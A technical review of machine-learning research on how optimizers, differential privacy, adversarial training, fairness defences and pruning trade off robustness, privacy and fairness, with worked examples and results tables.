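In an invented dataset of three-pixel images, the middle pixel is always the average of its neighbours. Every image then satisfies x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ = 0, so the pattern (1, −2, 1) never occurs. The gradient of a linear model is a weighted sum of training images, so it satisfies the same equation. For example, it could be (3, 1, −1), since 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. SGD subtracts a multiple of this gradient, which leaves the weight on the missing pattern unchanged. Adam's first step keeps only the gradient's signs, (1, 1, −1), and 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. Adam therefore puts weight on a pattern that never occurs in the data, and an attacker can exploit this by changing the middle pixel relative to its neighbours.

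Ma and colleagues analyze sign gradient descent, which is Adam without its memory of past gradients. They show that the unneeded weight grows until the error on the main pattern starts to swing around zero, and that nothing reduces the weight after that. In a simulation with three inputs, the loss under attack was 1.146 times as high as with ordinary gradient descent, within the predicted range of 1.04 to 1.15. The effect is real in this setting but small. On Imagenette, by comparison, moderate random noise left the SGD model with 67% accuracy and the Adam model with 29%.

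For neural networks, the paper replaces the length of w with the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible change in output per unit of change in input. Computing it exactly is impractical, so the paper multiplies the layers' constants to get an upper bound. Networks trained with SGD had the lowest bound on all seven datasets. But the bound is a poor guide to how much robustness differs between optimizers. On CIFAR-100 it was 40.4 for SGD and 41.9 for Adam, a difference of less than 4%, while robust accuracy differed by ten percentage points.

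### The effect depends on the architecture

Two years earlier, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) published evidence in *Robust ART* that SGD's advantage is not general. Their benchmark, usually written RobustART, covers 49 standard network designs and more than ten training techniques on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They tested each technique by training selected networks with and without it, keeping everything else the same.

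Switching from SGD to AdamW made ResNet and RegNetX, two common families of convolutional networks, less robust to most kinds of disturbance. For MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2, which are lightweight convolutional networks, AdamW helped. The largest MobileNetV3 improved on every measure they list:

| MobileNetV3 | SGD | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| Robustness to a gradient attack | 11.4 | 21.6 |
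| Robustness to natural corruptions | 30.2 | 36.5 |

The rise in clean accuracy suggests that SGD had trained this network poorly, so some of the gain in robustness may come from better training. But robustness to the attack almost doubled, a far larger improvement than on clean images. Tang and colleagues could not make the same comparison for transformers, the design behind most language models, because SGD failed to train them in this setup.

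Most of the 2023 experiments used small convolutional networks or a ResNet, for which RobustART also favours SGD, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Ma and colleagues tested one vision transformer, but they retrained only its final layers, and the rest had already been trained with Adam. Their paper cites neither Tang and colleagues nor Khoury. A reader who relied on it alone could easily conclude that SGD is the safer choice for any network, although the counterexample was already public.

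### Muon in 2026

People began using the Muon optimizer to train large language models because it is fast. Two 2026 studies examined its effect on robustness. Yan and colleagues studied deliberate attacks and used adversarial training for every model. The table shows the share of images that the best saved version of each model still classified correctly when the attacker could choose among several types of change. The training covered two of those types.

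| Network and dataset | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | **40.4%** | 36.5% | 39.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 37.7% | 37.2% | **37.9%** |
| WideResNet-34-20, CIFAR-10 | 36.5% | 34.7% | **39.2%** |
| ViT-B (transformer), CIFAR-10 | **29.6%** | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| ViT-L (transformer), CIFAR-10 | **32.5%** | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | **20.2%** | 2.5% | 16.2% |

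Muon scored higher than AdamW in all six rows, but SGD scored highest in four of them. AdamW's low scores on transformers are weak evidence against it, because those models correctly classified only about 27% of unaltered images. Their training had largely failed, and better settings might have fixed it. Yan and colleagues say that Muon also needs more tuning on ImageNet, where they tested only 2,000 images.

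Developers using Muon also had to choose carefully when to stop training. The WideResNet-34-20 model's robust accuracy fell from 39.2% at its best to 11.1% by the end of training, while its accuracy on clean images rose from 76% to 87%. A developer who watched only clean accuracy would have kept the less robust version. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss, reached 40.6% robust accuracy on WideResNet-34-10, compared with 37.9% for Muon. SAM took 12% longer in one timed comparison.

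Yan and colleagues prove that Muon, combined with weight decay, limits how much each layer can magnify its input. The limit is roughly one divided by the weight decay, or the layer's initial magnification if that is higher. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used a weight decay of 0.0005, which puts the limit near 2,000 for every layer. This is far too high to guarantee robustness, and Yan and colleagues describe the result as a structural property rather than a tight certificate.

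In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), Ruan, Zhang and colleagues studied distribution shift, in which inputs differ from the training data without anyone trying to fool the model. They trained a ResNet and a vision transformer on clean ImageNet photographs and tested them on versions with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion. They also trained two small language models and tested how well they predicted text with typing errors. Muon had the best average result for all four models, although SGD was slightly better on the ResNet for blur and digital distortion.

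SGD beat Adam on the ResNet but lost to it on the transformer, so the better optimizer again depended on the architecture. In adversarial training, however, SGD did much better than AdamW on transformers.

Ruan and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately and repeated the training three times, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. They also measured the margin between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. In the transformer's last layer, it averaged 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. But in their main comparison, they gave each optimizer the same training budget and then compared scores on corrupted inputs. A model that is better overall will also score higher on corrupted inputs, so part of Muon's lead may reflect faster learning. The 2023 study separates robustness from overall performance more cleanly because its models had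 similar accuracy on clean inputs.

### Group fairness and the safety of language models

The optimizer can also affect group fairness. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares SGD and Adam on several image datasets. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, SGD tended to give higher accuracy and smaller gaps between groups. On Fitz17k, a set of images of skin conditions, Adam performed better overall, with competitive fairness scores. Across the datasets, the optimizer affected fairness more strongly and consistently than model size or batch size. Many earlier studies of bias used only one optimizer, sometimes without adjusting its learning rate, so some of their rankings of fairness methods may depend on that choice.

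*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses census data on income to compare algorithms that limit unfairness during training. Two of the algorithms improved three fairness measures relative to plain SGD, with a moderate loss of accuracy. But plain SGD had no fairness limit to satisfy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimizer.

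None of these studies measures whether a language model refuses harmful requests. The models that Ruan and colleagues trained with Muon were small text predictors, and the tests covered typing errors and later fine-tuning. Some researchers approach safety through optimization. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) makes safety training more robust by applying zeroth-order optimization, which estimates a step from loss values without computing gradients. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, cites a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues that examines safety during fine-tuning from "an optimization perspective". A direct test would give copies of one pretrained model the same safety training, each with a different optimizer (SGD, Adam or Muon), and count how often each copy complied with harmful requests. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test.

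### Does accuracy itself cost robustness?

Some researchers have argued that accuracy and robustness conflict regardless of the optimizer. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that such a trade-off exists in a simple setting.

Suppose each example has one strong feature, +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature barely predicts the label. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its expected value is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 moves the average to the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. A model that uses only the strong feature stays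 95% accurate, since a shift of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. The most accurate model is therefore easy to fool, and the robust model is about five points less accurate. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) stresses that this conflict remains even with unlimited data and the best possible classifier.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern in 18 ImageNet classifiers. On its fitted curve, an attacker needs only about a third as much change per pixel at 80% accuracy as at 60%. But the classifiers also differed in design, so accuracy may not have been the cause. In RobustART, larger networks within most families were both more accurate and more robust. Two networks with nearly the same size and clean accuracy, WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, scored 36.6 and 23.7 against the same gradient attack.

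Results for adversarial training are mixed too. In RobustART, it reduced a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8%. With a modified form, a vision transformer's clean accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.0%, and its robustness to the weakest set of attacks more than doubled. The accuracy gain disappeared when Tang and colleagues used a better recipe for ordinary training, which reached 75.1% without adversarial training and 74.7% with it. The gain probably came from fixing a poor baseline, but the 0.4-point loss under the better recipe is still very small.

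The answer also depends on the data and on what "robustness" means. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), a review of such conflicts, concludes that training for adversarial robustness may raise accuracy when the training set is small and is likely to lower it when the set is large. Robustness to wrongly labelled training data tends to go together with accuracy. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training data but break elsewhere. It proposes that models rely on the causes of the outcome they predict, which should stay useful when conditions change. The trade-off would remain on the original test data, where a model that gives up a working shortcut still loses accuracy.

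The optimizer results are compatible with only a mild trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. In the 2023 study, SGD had the lowest clean accuracy on six of the seven datasets, by at most 2.4 percentage points, and its lead in robust accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 18 points.

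## Defences for privacy, robustness and fairness interfere, 2019 to 2026

Researchers usually tested each defence only against the risk it was meant to reduce, such as leaks of personal data or wrong answers under attack. Two papers in 2019 measured how common defences affected other risks. Training with differential privacy reduced accuracy far more for a rare group than for a common one, and training for adversarial robustness made it easier to work out whose data a model had learned from.

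### How private training works

Differential privacy compares training on two datasets, d and d′, that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible results,

Pr[M(d) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ R] + δ.

With δ = 0, this is the strict form of the definition. In practice δ is a small allowance, often one in a million.

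The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, which dates from 2016. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example.
3. Clip the gradients: if g is longer than a fixed bound C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise, with a standard deviation proportional to C, to every component.
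5. Divide by the batch size and take an ordinary SGD step.

Clipping limits how much any one record can contribute, and added noise masks the contribution that remains. Each training step uses some of a fixed privacy budget, and training has to stop when the budget runs out.

An invented batch contains nine examples from a common group and one from a rare group. The model already performs fairly well on the common group, so that group's gradients are small. To keep the arithmetic simple, each group's gradients affect only one weight, which is different for each group. The clipping bound is 1.

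| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the batch | 9 | 1 |
| Length of each gradient | 2 | 12 |
| Group total before clipping | 18 | 12 |
| Group total after clipping | 9 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Clipping halves the common group's gradients but cuts the rare group's gradient to a twelfth, so the rare group's share of the total falls from 40% to 10%. The noise barely affects the common group's total of 9, but it pushes the rare group's weight in the wrong direction in about 11% of such batches. The model therefore learns the rare group slowly, so that group's gradients stay large and clipping keeps shrinking them.

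### Rare digits and darker faces

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) used handwritten digits to show that differentially private training can reduce accuracy much more for an underrepresented class than for a common one. They cut the number of 8s in the training set from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on the 8s and 99% on the 2s. Clipping gradients alone, or adding noise alone, lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93%. Doing both lowered it to 77%, while accuracy on the 2s was 98%. The average gradient for the 8s rose to a length of 170 and was still 110 at the end of training, compared with 11 for the common digits.

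The privacy guarantee in this test was (ε, δ) = (6.23, 10⁻⁶), which is fairly loose because e^6.23 is about 500. Even so, the model lost a lot of accuracy on the rare digit. Larger batches narrowed the gap but used more of the privacy budget.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar effects in more realistic tasks, although some of this evidence is weaker. They trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker faces. The test set had the same proportions, so only about 83 of its 5,000 faces were darker-skinned, and these came from a different collection of photographs. On tweets, private models lost much more accuracy on African-American English than on Standard American English. But to speed up training, the researchers had added emoji to about 90% of the tweets, and each emoji revealed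 both the sentiment and the dialect. On photographs of plants and animals, private training hurt most of the smaller classes but not reptiles, which were also fairly rare.

Anyone with DP-SGD could have measured a model's errors by class from 2016. Training time does not explain the delay of about three years, since the digit model took only about four hours to train. The question of demographic differences was newer, since the well-known comparison of commercial face recognition across skin colours appeared in 2018.

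### When the majority loses more

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the digit test and added two sets of census records, Adult and Dutch, from which the model predicts income.

| Group | Records | Ordinary training | Private training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 5,958 | 99.0% | 92.0% | −7.1 |
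| Digit 8 | 500 | 92.9% | 24.9% | −68.1 |
| Adult, men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% | −7.4 |
| Adult, women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% | −2.8 |
| Dutch, men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% | −15.3 |
| Dutch, women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% | −4.7 |

In the Adult dataset, men lost more accuracy than women even though they were the majority. In Dutch, where the groups were almost equal in size, men lost about three times as much as women. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also observed that groups with low accuracy tended to lose the most ("the poor become poorer"). That pattern holds in Adult, where the ordinary model was already less accurate for men, but not in Dutch.

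Gradient length explains all three datasets better than group size does. Xu and colleagues analyse a single batch, using a slightly different kind of noise, and show that the expected error in a group's average gradient is at most

(1/n) · [C/ε + Σ max(0, |gᵢ| − C)],

where n is the number of the group's examples in the batch. The first term comes from the noise and matters most for small groups. The second is the amount that clipping removes, which depends on how long the group's gradients are. If C/ε is 0.8 in the invented batch, the limit is about 1.1 for the common group and 11.8 for the rare one. If the gradient lengths were the other way round, the limits would be 11.1 and 1.8, and the majority would suffer more. On both census datasets, men's gradients were much longer than women's during private training.

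This analysis suggests a remedy, which Xu and colleagues call DPSGD-F. It raises the clipping bound for a group if an unusually large share of its gradients exceed a base bound C₀:

C for the group = C₀ × (1 + share of the group's gradients above C₀ ÷ share of all gradients above C₀).

If 80% of one group's gradients are above C₀, compared with 40% overall, that group's bound is 3C₀. A group with 20% above C₀ gets 1.5C₀. DPSGD-F sets the noise according to the largest bound, so everyone gets at least the promised privacy, and the group with the smaller bound gets more. It therefore makes the loss of accuracy more even across groups by giving them different levels of privacy. It also requires a record of each person's group, which a developer may not have.

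Later work offers two other explanations for the unfairness. Esipova and colleagues attributed it to clipping changing the gradient's direction. In the invented batch, the total gradient points partly towards the rare group before clipping (18 to 12) and hardly at all afterwards (9 to 1). According to a 2023 study cited in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), the unfairness comes from reusing settings that suit ordinary training, and it need not appear if developers tune the private model separately.

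Tuning clearly matters, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Two studies used nearly the same digits, and accuracy on the 8s was 77% in the one with a learning rate of 0.05 and 25% in the one with a rate of 0.01. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose the learning rate that worked best for the private model and tried several combinations of clipping and noise at each privacy level, but the accuracy gap between the 8s and 2s never fell below about 20 points.

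### Why robust training exposes its training data

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer for every slightly altered version of an image, but in practice it can do this only for images in the training set. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) shows that the resulting robustness often does not extend to new images, and that an attacker can use this difference to identify which images were used in training.

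One of their models, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, withstood a gradient attack on 96% of its training images but only 47% of new ones. Someone can use this gap to guess whether a photograph was in the training set by altering it with the same attack and answering "yes" only if the model still labels it correctly. The guess is right for 96% of training images and for the 53% of new images that the model mislabels. With equal numbers of each, that gives (96 + 53) / 2 ≈ 75% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. This method does not work on the ordinary model, because the attack fools it on every image.

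Song and colleagues used a slightly finer version that guesses "yes" if the model's confidence in the right label is above a threshold. They tried it on both unaltered and altered images. For the three defences with a mathematical guarantee, they also used the lowest confidence the guarantee allows. The table shows the share of correct guesses for the best of these attacks.

| Training method | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
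|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial, gradient attack | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| Adversarial, distributional | 64.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial, output difference | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Guaranteed, duality | 64.5% | 50.6% | not tested |
| Guaranteed, abstract interpretation | 67.1% | 50.8% | not tested |
| Guaranteed, interval bounds | 76.1% | 52.7% | not tested |

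The face images were the only dataset on which all six defences increased the risk, although the paper states the result generally. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, models trained with the three guaranteed defences leaked less than ordinarily trained ones. Those models had learned the training set poorly, with less than 90% accuracy on it, so an attacker had little to detect. When Song and colleagues trained a small network on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which it could fit, one of the guaranteed defences raised the attack's success from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%.

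Other tests support the explanation. The best attack was right 57% of the time when the model trained on no altered images, 67% when half were altered, 72% when three quarters were and 76% when all were. Training against larger alterations also increased the leak. Song and colleagues then removed ten images from the training set, retrained the model and measured how much its confidence on those images changed. They did this six times. The robust model's confidence changed more than the ordinary model's, so individual images had influenced it more. All the attack figures describe a worst case, however, because the researchers picked the threshold that gave the most correct guesses.

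Song and colleagues said the gap existed because the security and privacy fields usually studied such defences separately. Their paper drew on both fields, since co-author Reza Shokri had earlier helped design a standard membership inference attack.

### Side effects in other directions

Adversarial training can also widen the gaps between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair*, by Han Xu and colleagues, reported that it leaves some classes with much lower accuracy and robustness than others. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of such side effects by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, cites several other studies that found uneven accuracy and reports that the gap grows as developers train against larger changes to the inputs. Privacy losses can be uneven too. On Song and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 model, the strongest membership attack was right for 69% of car pictures and 91% of cat pictures. But a class such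 as "cat" is not a demographic group, so these results do not show that adversarial training harms minorities.

The table gives the usual direction of the effects that Duddu and colleagues found in the literature.

| Defence | Adversarial examples | Membership inference | Unequal treatment of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | less risk (its purpose) | more | more |
| Differential privacy | usually more | less risk (its purpose) | more |
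| Group fairness training | more | more | less risk (its purpose) |
| Explanations of decisions | more | more | mixed |

Some entries rest on only one or two studies, and the census results show that even a well-studied entry has exceptions. Fairness training can expose people in a minority group because the model comes to treat the group more equally by memorising some of its records. In some tests, differentially private training made models look more robust only because it had made their gradients useless to the attacker. Attacks that did not need gradients still worked. Security researchers had met the same problem with flat gradients in 2013.

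An explanation shows a user which features or training examples led to a decision, so it also reveals information about the model and its data. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, another survey, report that explanations put outliers and hard-to-learn members of minority groups at higher risk of exposure than the majority. These groups may also get less accurate explanations, and a company can manipulate explanations to make an unfair model look fair. Using simple models, which people can understand without a separate explanation, can also conflict with fairness. For a broad class of simplifications that ignore group membership, a more complex model exists that is both more accurate and fairer. But in experiments the trade-off depends heavily on the data and on how researchers measure simplicity.

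### Overfitting and memorization as common causes

Duddu and colleagues argue that two properties of a model explain most of these effects. Overfitting is the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. Memorization of a record is the probability that the model labels the record correctly after training on it, minus the probability if that record is left out. A defence that changes either property also changes every risk that depends on that property.

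The framework lists eight factors that influence overfitting or memorization:

- the size of the training set;
- the length of its "tail", meaning how many classes have few examples;
- the number of input features;
- how strongly the model prefers stable features, which stay useful when conditions change;
- the smoothness of the loss;
- how easily someone can tell datasets, groups or models apart from the model's outputs;
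- the distance between training records and the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes;
- the model's capacity, or number of weights.

To predict how a defence affects a risk, a researcher checks whether each factor rises or falls with the defence and with the risk. The defence should increase the risk if the two directions match and reduce it if they differ. Six factors apply to adversarial training and membership inference.

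| Factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training set | rises | falls | lower |
| Length of tail | falls | rises | lower |
| Preference for stable features | rises | falls | lower |
| Training records stand out in outputs | rises | rises | higher |
| Distance to decision boundary | rises | falls | lower |
| Capacity | rises | rises | higher |

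Experiments show that the risk rises, so four of the six factors give the wrong prediction. The method predicts the rise only if someone decides that the fourth row matters most, because membership inference exploits differences in outputs. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that such choices need expert knowledge. They also acknowledge that the method does not cover how differential privacy or adversarial training affects discrimination, because the tail factor counts classes, not demographic groups. The framework therefore organises known results well but cannot predict Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's finding.

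The survey is more useful for showing what researchers had not tested. It pairs each of seven defences with each of eight risks, and Duddu and colleagues could find no published study of 14 of the 56 combinations.

| Defence | Risks with no study found |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | inferring a person's attributes |
| Removing outliers from the data | model theft, reconstructing data, inferring properties of the dataset |
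| Watermarking a model | adversarial examples |
| Fingerprinting a model | poisoned data, reconstructing data, inferring attributes, inferring properties of the dataset, discrimination |
| Differential privacy | model theft |
| Group fairness training | model theft, reconstructing data |
| Explanations | inferring properties of the dataset |

Watermarks and fingerprints help owners prove that someone has copied their model, and fingerprinting alone accounts for five of the 14 missing pairs. Duddu and colleagues searched Google Scholar and concentrated on leading venues, so they may have missed work on some of the 14 that uses other terms.

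The study tested two of the pairs, chosen because the researchers already had the code. They predicted that fairness training would make it harder to reconstruct people's data from a model's outputs, but only if each record had few features. On census records with 10 features, fairness training raised the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95 but lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 78%. With 20 or 30 features, it made almost no difference to the reconstruction error.

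The other prediction was that explanations would reveal the make-up of the training data. An attacker tried to tell from explanations alone whether women made up 50% or 10% of the records. The attacker was right 65% to 81% of the time with 15 features, depending on the type of explanation, and 50% to 60% of the time with 35 features. Larger models leaked more. The test compared the attacker with random guessing, so it does not show whether explanations reveal more than the model's predictions already do.

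A more thorough test would have to vary the factors one at a time across many defences. *Amulet*, a software library for such experiments, still listed this work as missing in 2025.

### Using several defences at once

A company may need to protect the same model against several risks. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) surveyed all 28 pairs of eight defences and found that researchers had not explored half of them. Every pair that included adversarial robustness or differential privacy had been studied at least once, so the gaps were again mostly among less popular defences.

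Researchers can combine two defences in a new training objective, but this takes expertise and usually weakens one defence or the model's accuracy. Adversarial robustness and fairness are hard to combine this way because robust training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records and fairness training brings it closer. A simpler rule is to apply the defences at different stages (before, during or after training), but this can also fail. For example, one kind of watermark uses a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give a chosen answer. If the owner plants the pattern in the data, later adversarial training can suppress the backdoor.

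The 2024 paper replaces the simple rule with a short procedure called Def\Con. If two defences work at the same stage, they conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset, because that overrides the earlier one. If they work at different stages, they conflict when the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one removes, as in the watermark example. Def\Con checks three or more defences in pairs.

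Def\Con had a balanced accuracy of 86% on 30 previously untested combinations, compared with 36% for the simple rule. Balanced accuracy averages the results for conflicting and compatible pairs, so guessing would score 50%. Def\Con scored 90% on eight combinations from earlier papers, but this is weaker evidence because its designers had used earlier work to develop it. The experiments covered only two image datasets, and Def\Con predicts whether the defences will still work but doesn't predict whether the model will still be accurate.

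### Language models

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, ran a similar check on language models. They took 32 models, each with a defence for safety, fairness or privacy, and measured the risks the defence was not meant to address. Some defences trained the model on preferred answers, while others tried to make it forget harmful or private material. Of 166 comparisons, 128 (77%) showed a statistically significant change. The risk rose in 83 of these and fell in 45.

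In the 18 models that Meng and colleagues trained themselves, the balance depended on the purpose of the defence.

| Purpose of the defence | Other risks that rose | Other risks that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 22 | 8 |
| Privacy | 11 | 12 |
| Safety | 9 | 17 |

Fairness defences harmed privacy in 14 of 17 comparisons, while privacy defences had mixed effects on fairness. One privacy defence reduced agreement with stereotypes by 23% in a small Llama model but increased it by 13% in a Gemma model.

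Meng and colleagues ran each comparison five times, but the runs differed only in the random choices the model made while generating text. A significant result therefore applies to one trained model, and a second model trained with the same defence might behave differently. About eight of the 166 comparisons would look significant by chance alone. To check whether any further training would have the same effect, the researchers trained models on school mathematics problems in four of the cases where risk had risen. Risk fell in two cases and rose much less than with the defence in the other two. The defence itself is therefore a likely cause in those four cases, but they were not a random sample.

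Some side effects appeared only under a stronger test than direct requests. After training to forget harmful material, one model was 31% less likely to comply with direct requests for private information, but it leaked 13% more email addresses when an attacker used prompts designed to extract them. Another model responded to direct requests as before but leaked 60% more addresses under attack.

Meng and colleagues also looked for neurons that had opposite effects on the risk a defence was meant to reduce and the side risk it increased. In five cases, freezing the weights linked to these neurons during training offset 35% to 196% of the increase in side risk, and the defences still met their original targets. A figure above 100% means that the side risk ended up lower than before the defence.

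Most evidence on how differential privacy affects bias in language models comes from fine-tuning, and one earlier study found that fine-tuning with differential privacy can increase stereotyped output. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) examined VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start (ε = 2). The paper compared VaultGemma with two ordinary Gemma models by checking which of two similar sentences each model gave the higher probability. A score of 50 means no preference for stereotypes.

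| Test | VaultGemma (1B, private) | Gemma 3 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and jobs, no grammatical clue | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| Pronouns and jobs, with grammatical clue | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Sentence pairs on nine kinds of bias | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| Choice of a follow-up sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |

The private model showed less preference for stereotypes in three of these four tests. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that private training weakens memorised links between groups and stereotypes. But the advantage did not carry over reliably to the text the models wrote, where results varied with the measure. Two other tests, on multiple-choice questions and on predictions from personal records, were almost useless because the models often did little better than guessing, and a model that guesses at random looks unbiased.

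Even the clearer results may not be due to privacy. In the follow-up test, VaultGemma was also the worst at telling a sensible sentence from an unrelated one (87%, compared with 88% and 90%), and the model that did this best had the strongest preference for stereotypes. A weaker model may have learned fewer associations of every kind. Neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy, because one model belongs to a different generation of Gemma and the other has twice as many weights. A cleaner test would compare VaultGemma with a model of the same design and size, trained on the same data but without the clipping and noise.

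## Compressed image classifiers and fairness, 2019 to 2022

Researchers have pruned neural networks since the late 1980s. For about thirty years they judged the results mainly by how many weights they could remove and how accurate the network remained. By 2019 two groups had also tested pruned networks against adversarial examples. But pruning and fairness had separate research communities, as Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) observe in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*.

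The data and methods for a joint study existed by 2015. CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labeled for sex and age, came out that year, as did a widely used method for pruning large networks. The first comparison of pruned networks' errors across demographic groups seems to date from 2020. As with private training, the question of demographic errors was fairly new, so the division between the fields explains only part of the delay.

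### Thirty models at each level

In 2019 Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google, and four colleagues reported that pruning harms predictions on a small subset of images far more than on the rest. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) then asked whether the harm falls on particular groups of people. They trained a ResNet-18 to decide whether the person in a CelebA photograph has blond hair. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, and blond people not labelled male 14%.

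The researchers pruned networks by removing the smallest weights in stages during training, until between 30% and 99% of all weights were gone. They also tried two forms of 8-bit quantization on trained models. Two networks trained in the same way will classify some images differently because of random choices during training, so they trained 30 models for each level of pruning.

An image is a "compression identified exemplar" if the most common answer differs between the compressed and uncompressed models. For example, if 18 of 30 uncompressed models call a person blond but only 13 of 30 pruned models do, the photograph is an exemplar because the majority answer has changed. If all 30 uncompressed models and 16 of the 30 pruned ones say "blond", the photograph is not an exemplar, even though 14 fewer models give that answer after pruning.

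Hooker and colleagues therefore added a score that sums the changes in the number of votes for each answer. The first photograph scores 5 + 5 = 10 and the second 14 + 14 = 28. An auditor can rank the images in a dataset by this score and inspect the highest-scoring ones.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.73% | |
| 30% pruned | 94.75% | 555 |
| 50% pruned | 94.81% | 638 |
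| 70% pruned | 94.44% | 990 |
| 90% pruned | 94.07% | 3,229 |
| 95% pruned | 93.39% | 5,057 |
| 99% pruned | 90.98% | 8,754 |
| 8 bits, hybrid | 94.65% | 404 |
| 8 bits, fixed-point | 94.65% | 414 |

As pruning increased from 30% to 95%, accuracy fell by less than 1.4 percentage points while the number of exemplars rose ninefold. Some of the 555 exemplars at 30% pruning are probably noise, since two separate sets of 30 unpruned models would also label borderline photographs differently.

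Accuracy on the exemplars was only 40% to 53%, depending on the level of pruning. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that these images are difficult, but much of the low accuracy follows from the definition of an exemplar. With only two possible answers, either the full models' majority or the pruned models' majority must be wrong about every exemplar. A more informative result is that rare attributes were more common among the highest-scoring images than in the training data. An auditor can find those images without records of anyone's sex or age, but must train many models to do so.

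### A 49.54% increase that began at 0.93%

The study's best-known figure concerns false positives, meaning people without blond hair whom the model classifies as blond. At 95% pruning, the false positive rate rose in relative terms by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for everyone else. The table shows the underlying rates, averaged over 10 models.

| Group | Model | All errors | False positives | False negatives |
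|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | full | 2.37% | 0.93% | 62.65% |
| | pruned | 2.95% | 1.39% | 67.92% |
| Not male | full | 7.15% | 4.12% | 19.09% |
| | pruned | 8.92% | 4.39% | 26.78% |
| Young | full | 5.17% | 2.59% | 21.35% |
| | pruned | 6.23% | 2.67% | 28.57% |
| Not young | full | 5.73% | 3.18% | 24.47% |
| | pruned | 7.78% | 4.32% | 33.13% |

After pruning, the false positive rate was 0.46 percentage points higher for men, or about five more mistakes for every 1,000 men without blond hair, and 0.27 points higher for everyone else. The rate for men was still less than a third of the rate for everyone else.

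Total error rose by almost the same proportion in both groups, 24.49% for men and 24.67% for people not labelled male. In percentage points, it rose about three times as much for people not labelled male (1.77 points, compared with 0.58 for men). Their false negative rate, the share of blond people whom the model fails to recognise as blond, also rose more, by 7.69 points compared with 5.27 for men.

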